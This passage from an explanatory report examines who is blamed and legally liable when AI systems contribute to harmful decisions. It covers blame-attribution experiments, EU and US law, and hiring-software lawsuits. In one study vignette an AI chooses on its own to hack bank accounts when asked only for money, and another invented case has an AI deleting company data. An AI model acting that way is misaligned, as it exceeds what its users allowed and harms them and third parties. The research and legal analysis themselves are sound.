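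In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer changed the threshold of the better system so that it caught nearly every defective item but also raised false alarms for 65% of the good ones. The students' measured share rose from 43% to 85%. An agency that sets its fraud tool to flag claimants aggressively may likewise leave most of the decision to its officers, whether or not it gives them time to make it.

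### What a causal share leaves out

The measure counts any independence from the system as a human contribution, including carelessness, so an officer who ignored the tool and tossed a coin over every claim would have a causal share of 100%. It also gives a score of 0 to both an officer who copies every flag unread and one who studies every file and happens to agree each time. The decorator could blame the officer who copies the flags because she contributed nothing.

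The formula also leaves out the developer and the agency. Both shaped the system's output, but the formula attributes that output to the machine. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) partly addresses this by applying a measure of blameworthiness to the decision to deploy a system. This measure multiplies the increase in the probability of harm by a factor that lowers the blame if the alternative would have had serious drawbacks. If officers would wrongly stop 1% of benefits working alone and 3% with the tool, the increase is 2 percentage points. The agency would be less to blame for that increase if working without the tool would have delayed everyone's payments by months.

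Douer and Meyer's original measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much an officer contributed to one wrong refusal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for single past events. These still concern only cause, but whether the officer should have phoned the decorator depends on her duties and what she could have known.

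### How observers divide the blame

Many people blame the AI itself, whatever philosophers think of its moral agency. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each juror considered two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

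The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

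In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was scaling up, as the second participant had done. In 27%, the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*, though it is a mistake only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, a view they don't fully commit to. In the decorator's case, the equivalent would be observers deciding that he should have kept clearer accounts. The effect on him might be smaller, because the victims in at least some of the invented cases had contributed to their own losses.

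Observers also assign more blame to whoever made the harmful choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. They gave a rating of 94 to a human who made the same choice after a vague instruction from an AI.

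Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either ignored security test results or never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, mostly when the user's request had been innocent, but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. If people judge reviewers in the same way, a news report that named the fraud tool's developer might reduce blame for the officer more than one that blamed the tool.

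Reviewers' sense of their own responsibility depends on whether they had a real choice. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, an AI left them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Decisions in the earlier rounds improved only when the AI left one option, which gave the overseers nothing to decide. The researchers also warn against pseudo-choices. A welfare agency, for example, should not be able to make its officers responsible for a decision by giving them a second, useless button.

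None of these experiments asked observers to compare a reviewer who follows a wrong score with one who overrides a correct one. The closest evidence comes from *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), in which participants could punish people for behaving selfishly. They punished selfish behavior more harshly when the person had been advised to be generous, and more mildly when the person had been advised to be selfish, than when the person had received no advice. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. When someone followed selfish advice, participants held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser, but they did not punish the follower differently.

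This suggests that reviewers will be blamed more for causing harm by overriding a good recommendation than by following a bad one. The comparison is loose, because selfishness is not the same as an honest mistake about a benefits claim. But it is consistent with some reviewers accepting scores they doubt because they fear blame. An agency that wants its officers to reject wrong flags would have to protect them when they reject a correct one for good reasons.

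## Who is legally liable along the chain

A wronged person may know who deserves blame and still not know whom she can sue. For example, an accountant who spent eight months off work for medical treatment applies for a job. The employer screens applicants with a vendor's software, which runs on a language model that the vendor rents from another company. The software infers from the gap in her CV that she is unlikely to stay long, and scores her 1.8 out of 5. The recruiter opens only applications that score at least 3, so she is rejected without anyone reading hers.

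If she lives in the EU, her position is roughly this:

| Party | Main duties | Can she sue it? | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Document the model for companies that build on it | Rarely | Training records, model versions |
| Vendor (developer) | Design and test the tool properly; follow the employer's instructions on her data | Sometimes, for its own breaches | Test results, scoring method |
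| Employer (deployer) | Avoid discrimination, oversee the tool, explain the decision | Yes | The cut-off of 3, the applications, who got the job |
| Recruiter (reviewer) | Follow the employer's procedures | Possibly, but the employer is the usual defendant | What she opened and read |

The employer is the easiest party to sue and may know very little about how the score came about.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

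The AI Act divides duties according to what each company does with the system. The *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, the provider must manage risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it.

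The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the system. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
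- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Retraining the hiring tool on the employer's own past hires could count, unless the vendor had planned for this when it assessed the tool.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs has probably done this.

Setting the cut-off at 3 would not normally make the employer a provider if the vendor designed the tool for customers to choose one.

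The chatbot example is the most awkward because the employer would have to provide documentation for a model it did not train. The original provider must normally cooperate and share information, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a restriction would take on a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

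These duties don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, and they give the accountant no claim for damages. She will be able to complain to a market surveillance authority, but any fine won't go to her. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

### The controller in data protection law

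The GDPR places the main duties on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The employer decides to use the accountant's CV to choose whom to interview, so it is a controller. A vendor that only follows the employer's instructions is a *processor*, with fewer duties. If the vendor also uses her CV to improve a product it sells to others, it becomes a controller for that use. Two companies that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers.

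The two laws can therefore give the same company different roles. Retraining the tool may make the employer a provider under the AI Act, but it was already a controller under the GDPR. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) stresses that the duty to involve a human follows whoever decides about the person. A contract can leave testing and logging to the vendor, but the vendor's paperwork can't show that anyone at the employer considered the accountant's application. Hennis goes slightly too far in assigning this duty to a single organisation, because under SCHUFA a company that supplies a decisive score may be making a decision of its own.

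The GDPR also lets the accountant claim compensation. If the employer and the vendor are both responsible for damage caused by the same unlawful processing, she can recover the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can reclaim the other's share. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. But the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious. She might get something for distress. To recover lost salary, she would have to show that she would otherwise have got the job, which is hard because nobody read her application.

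### Legal duties without the technical evidence

An employer that wants to defend or explain its decision may be unable to reconstruct it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov published in November 2026 by the privacy association IAPP, describes how this happens. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a tool that an employer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

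In the accountant's case, the employer might have her CV and her score of 1.8 but no way to find out whether the gap lowered it. Running her CV through the tool again would show only how the current version scores it. The employer could have prevented this by requiring version records in its contract, but a small firm may not have the bargaining power to get them.

Discrimination law partly relieves the applicant of this problem. In the EU, she can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but only if she first establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In a 2012 case, Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview, wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could count a complete refusal to disclose it as one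 sign of discrimination. An employer that can't explain why its software scored the accountant 1.8 therefore risks having a court count that against it, though the Court did not hold that a missing log amounts to a refusal.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring a claim against a developer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

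An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she need not prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer.

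Two sets of rules address the lack of evidence. If the claimant presents enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

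A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely to be true. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

According to the directive's preamble, a product without the logging that the law requires can be presumed defective. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, the developer of a high-risk system that keeps no logs should therefore face a greater risk of liability, even though it has no logs to disclose.

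This does little to help the accountant, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own. Most of the harms caused by a wrong profile are of these kinds, including a lost job, a refused loan or an unwanted ticket to Lyon.

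The directive is more relevant when an assistant's answer leads to physical harm. An assistant that mistakes a patient for a nurse might injure her by omitting a dosage warning. The developer could still argue that the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Software that generates advice for one user is different from a printed column, but courts have yet to decide how much that matters.

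### The AI Liability Directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It could have covered discrimination and financial loss where national law allowed compensation for them. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a deployer had, for example, failed to monitor a system as instructed, and that this failure had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that the failure caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her.

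The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. The accountant therefore depends on the GDPR and on national law, including discrimination rules, which differ between member states.

People in her position lost less than it seems. The proposal's preamble excluded harm caused by a human's decision when the AI had only given information or advice that the human took into account. An employer could have argued that its recruiter made the decision, and the accountant would have had to show that the recruiter never considered her. The directive would have given employers another reason to use nominal reviewers.

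### Workday as the employer's agent

In the United States, job applicants are trying to hold the vendor itself liable. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in a federal court in California. Four others who joined his age discrimination claim say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The main claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

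Federal discrimination law applies to employers and defines the term to include "any agent of" an employer, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) explains. An agent is a person or company that acts for another, not a piece of software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she let the agent theory proceed because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

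In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to bring their age claims together. She held that whether Workday's system disadvantaged them was a common question, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law protects only existing employees from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that argument, HR Dive reports, so an appeal could overturn that ruling.

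Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 weakened the vendor's position under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were also liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a firm that did medical screening for employers, which held that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities. She also held that California law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

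In the same ruling, Lin allowed a disability claim very similar to the accountant's to proceed. One plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health and reject people because of an "inferred health status". Lin decided only that the plaintiff could add these allegations, and did not rule on whether Workday's tools work this way.

Workday answers that its customers make the decisions. In November 2026, it asked Lin to refuse a nationwide class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people in the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. The company says a court would therefore have to examine job by job whether it acted as an agent. It also says there is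 no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the group.

One of Workday's arguments is weak. It says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications end that way anyway. A tool could halve older applicants' chances, from 4% to 2% for example, and nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence. Comparing the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the tool, would be much better evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over don't include it. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it isn't evidence that the tool is fair.

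The applicants also depend on Workday and its customers to find out whether software scored them. HR Dive reports that Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled its AI features. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), another judge held in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege might protect bias tests that Workday's lawyers had commissioned, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. A vendor may therefore be able to keep an unfavourable analysis confidential while the plaintiffs pay an expert to repeat it.

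Lin will hear Workday's two requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that its software discriminated against anyone. The federal government has turned against the disparate impact doctrine. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued in a memo that the guidelines for enforcing it conflict with federal law. Attorneys general from 14 states responded in September that the doctrine remains valid, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Private lawsuits such as Mobley's matter more while federal agencies are unlikely to bring their own.

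### Eightfold and the credit-reporting law

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another vendor, in a California state court in January 2026. It is undisputed that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they fit a job (Fortune, 2026). Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these scores are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a claim that does not require proof of bias.

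The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* sets out the Act's broad definition of a consumer report. The term covers any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or "personal characteristics", among other things, if a company uses or expects to use it to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others for a fee. The plaintiffs say Eightfold does this by combining job applications with data from employers and outside sources such as LinkedIn.

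If they are right, applicants would gain rights that the accountant lacks. An employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the score. Before rejecting her even partly because of the score, the employer would have to give her a copy of it and a description of her rights. She could then dispute errors with the vendor, which would have to investigate. She could also explain the gap in her CV while her application could still be considered.

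Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that the Act doesn't apply because it sells software that analyses information applicants provide, for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). Mills still described the question as open on 1 October.

Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the argument for treating a tool's output as a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles, to inferring qualities, such as "hireability". That makes sense as a point about the report's subject matter, but Eightfold's main defence concerns who produces the report. A spreadsheet can also calculate a score, but that doesn't make its maker a reporting agency. The plaintiffs' case is much stronger if Eightfold adds outside data about the applicant than if it only analyses her CV.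 According to National Law Review, Eightfold denies adding such data and says its platform uses what candidates intentionally share or customers provide.

In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs, under which a developer could count as a reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The Act's definition did not change, but the withdrawal may affect how much Eightfold would owe. Willful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each, without proof of loss. In an unrelated case, a federal appeals court overturned a $140 million verdict against CenturyLink because the company had interpreted the Act reasonably (Law360's *9th Circ. Wipes Out $140M Class Verdict Against CenturyLink*). Eightfold could therefore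 lose on whether its scores are consumer reports and still avoid these damages if its reading of the Act was reasonable. Applicants would then have to prove negligence and actual loss.

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question, rather than courts stretching an old law. Legislators could write clearer rules, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers more than credit files, and Congress passed it partly because people were losing jobs over reports they had never seen. If Eightfold's scores meet the Act's definition of a consumer report, applying the Act to them would not stretch it much.

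### When an assistant's action binds its user

In the third arrangement, the person the software profiled may herself be liable to others. If an assistant buys a ticket in its user's name, the railway will want to keep the money. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a legal agent or owe anyone a refund. Courts have generally treated what software does as the act of the person or company using it.

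In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's trading platform. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited, sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other traders had been mistaken about the price. The majority held that the trades were binding. No human had known about them when they happened, so the judges examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake.

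That approach worked because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. A language model that books a 6 a.m. ticket to Lyon is less predictable, and no programmer had considered that ticket. The traveller is still probably bound by the contract, because she asked for a booking and let the assistant pay, and the railway could not have known that the assistant had booked a ticket she didn't want. Legislation in most US states confirms that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

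If the assistant had bought the ticket without being asked, the result would be less certain. A court might ask whether she had given the railway reason to believe that the assistant could buy for her, such as by connecting it to her account. If she had, she could be bound by a purchase she never authorised. That seems hard on her, but otherwise users could blame their assistant to cancel any purchase they regretted.

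Companies are responsible for their assistants too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, an airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

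The traveller could still try to recover the fare from the assistant's developer. The Product Liability Directive excludes her loss, so her claim would depend mainly on the contract and consumer law. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not cover passenger transport. A developer that wants people to trust its assistant with money could promise to refund purchases outside a user's instructions, but a cheap ticket bought on a wrong guess might still be within those instructions.

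### Can developers pass liability on?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass on liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It thinks responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm, and wants the government to introduce an AI Bill and a new regulator.

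A developer can pass liability on to a customer through a contract that requires the customer to cover the developer's losses. The contract determines who finally pays, but it can't remove the profiled person's legal rights. A term between Workday and an employer, for example, would not stop an applicant from suing Workday. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* describes employers as caught between courts that widen vendors' liability and contracts that shift the cost back to customers. A small employer that has to accept such terms can become a corporate version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

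A developer can fairly reply that deployers make many of the important choices. The accountant's employer chose to use the tool, set the cut-off at 3 and told its recruiter not to open lower-scoring applications. The vendor may have advised against all of this. Workday's defence relies on the same point, which is a good one when customers do make different decisions with the same software.

But a deployer can control only what it knows about. If the tool marks down every applicant with a gap, the vendor can discover this with one test, while each customer would have to repeat it, probably with less data. The committee is right about faults in the tool itself, but the deployer is usually better placed to prevent harm from how it uses the tool. An employer that ignores a clear warning should not be able to blame the developer. Nor should a developer be able to rely on its customer's signature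 if it hid a known fault.

### How liability affects oversight

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 100 applicants a year, and a recruiter who reads their applications properly would prevent 60 of these rejections. If the employer has to pay for wrong rejections, and cares only about money, proper review is worthwhile when:

*nqD* > *K*

Here *n* is the number of wrong rejections that review prevents, *q* is the probability that a wrongly rejected person successfully claims, *D* is the average payment and *K* is the cost of review. With *n* = 60, *q* = 10%, *D* = €5,000 and *K* = €20,000, review saves €30,000 and is worth its cost. If *q* is only 5%, review saves €15,000, which is less than it costs.

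The basis of liability determines whether the employer makes this calculation at all:

| Basis of liability | Example | Effect on the employer's oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Negligence | It reviews as carefully as it expects a court to require |
| Product defect | Product Liability Directive | It gains little from review, because the developer pays |
| Role | An employer's liability for discriminatory hiring | It gains from any review that prevents unlawful rejections |

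Under a fault rule, an employer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if the accountant lost a job because of its software. This rule encourages real review if courts examine what reviewers did. If courts accept a signature as proof of care, the employer can avoid liability by paying €1,000 for nominal review instead of €20,000 for real review. The rule is still useful where someone knew of a danger and did nothing, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege.

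When the claim is for a product defect, the developer has a strong reason to fix the tool, because having taken care is no defence. Under the directive, it also can't reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming a third party, such as a reviewer, for failing to catch the error. But this gives the employer no reason of its own to pay for reviewers. A contract that passes some of the compensation cost to the employer could give it one, which is an argument for allowing such terms in moderation. If the contract passes on the whole cost, the developer has less reason to improve the tool.

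Under most discrimination laws, an employer is liable for an unlawful rejection whether a manager or software caused it. A nominal reviewer doesn't protect the employer, so it has a reason to find out which kind of review works. Under the agent theory in Mobley, the vendor could also be liable. But if a vendor is an agent only when customers delegate decisions to it, it can reduce its liability by having recruiters confirm every rejection. To prevent this, courts would need to examine whether those recruiters actually decided anything.

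The GDPR's approach to compensation seems the best starting point for profiling decisions. The claimant can recover full compensation from either company, so she doesn't have to work out whether the score or the cut-off was at fault. Each company also has a reason to keep records that would show the other was at fault. However, this approach works only if people bring claims. With a 5% chance of a successful claim, even an employer liable for every wrong rejection would save money by leaving the accountant's application unread.
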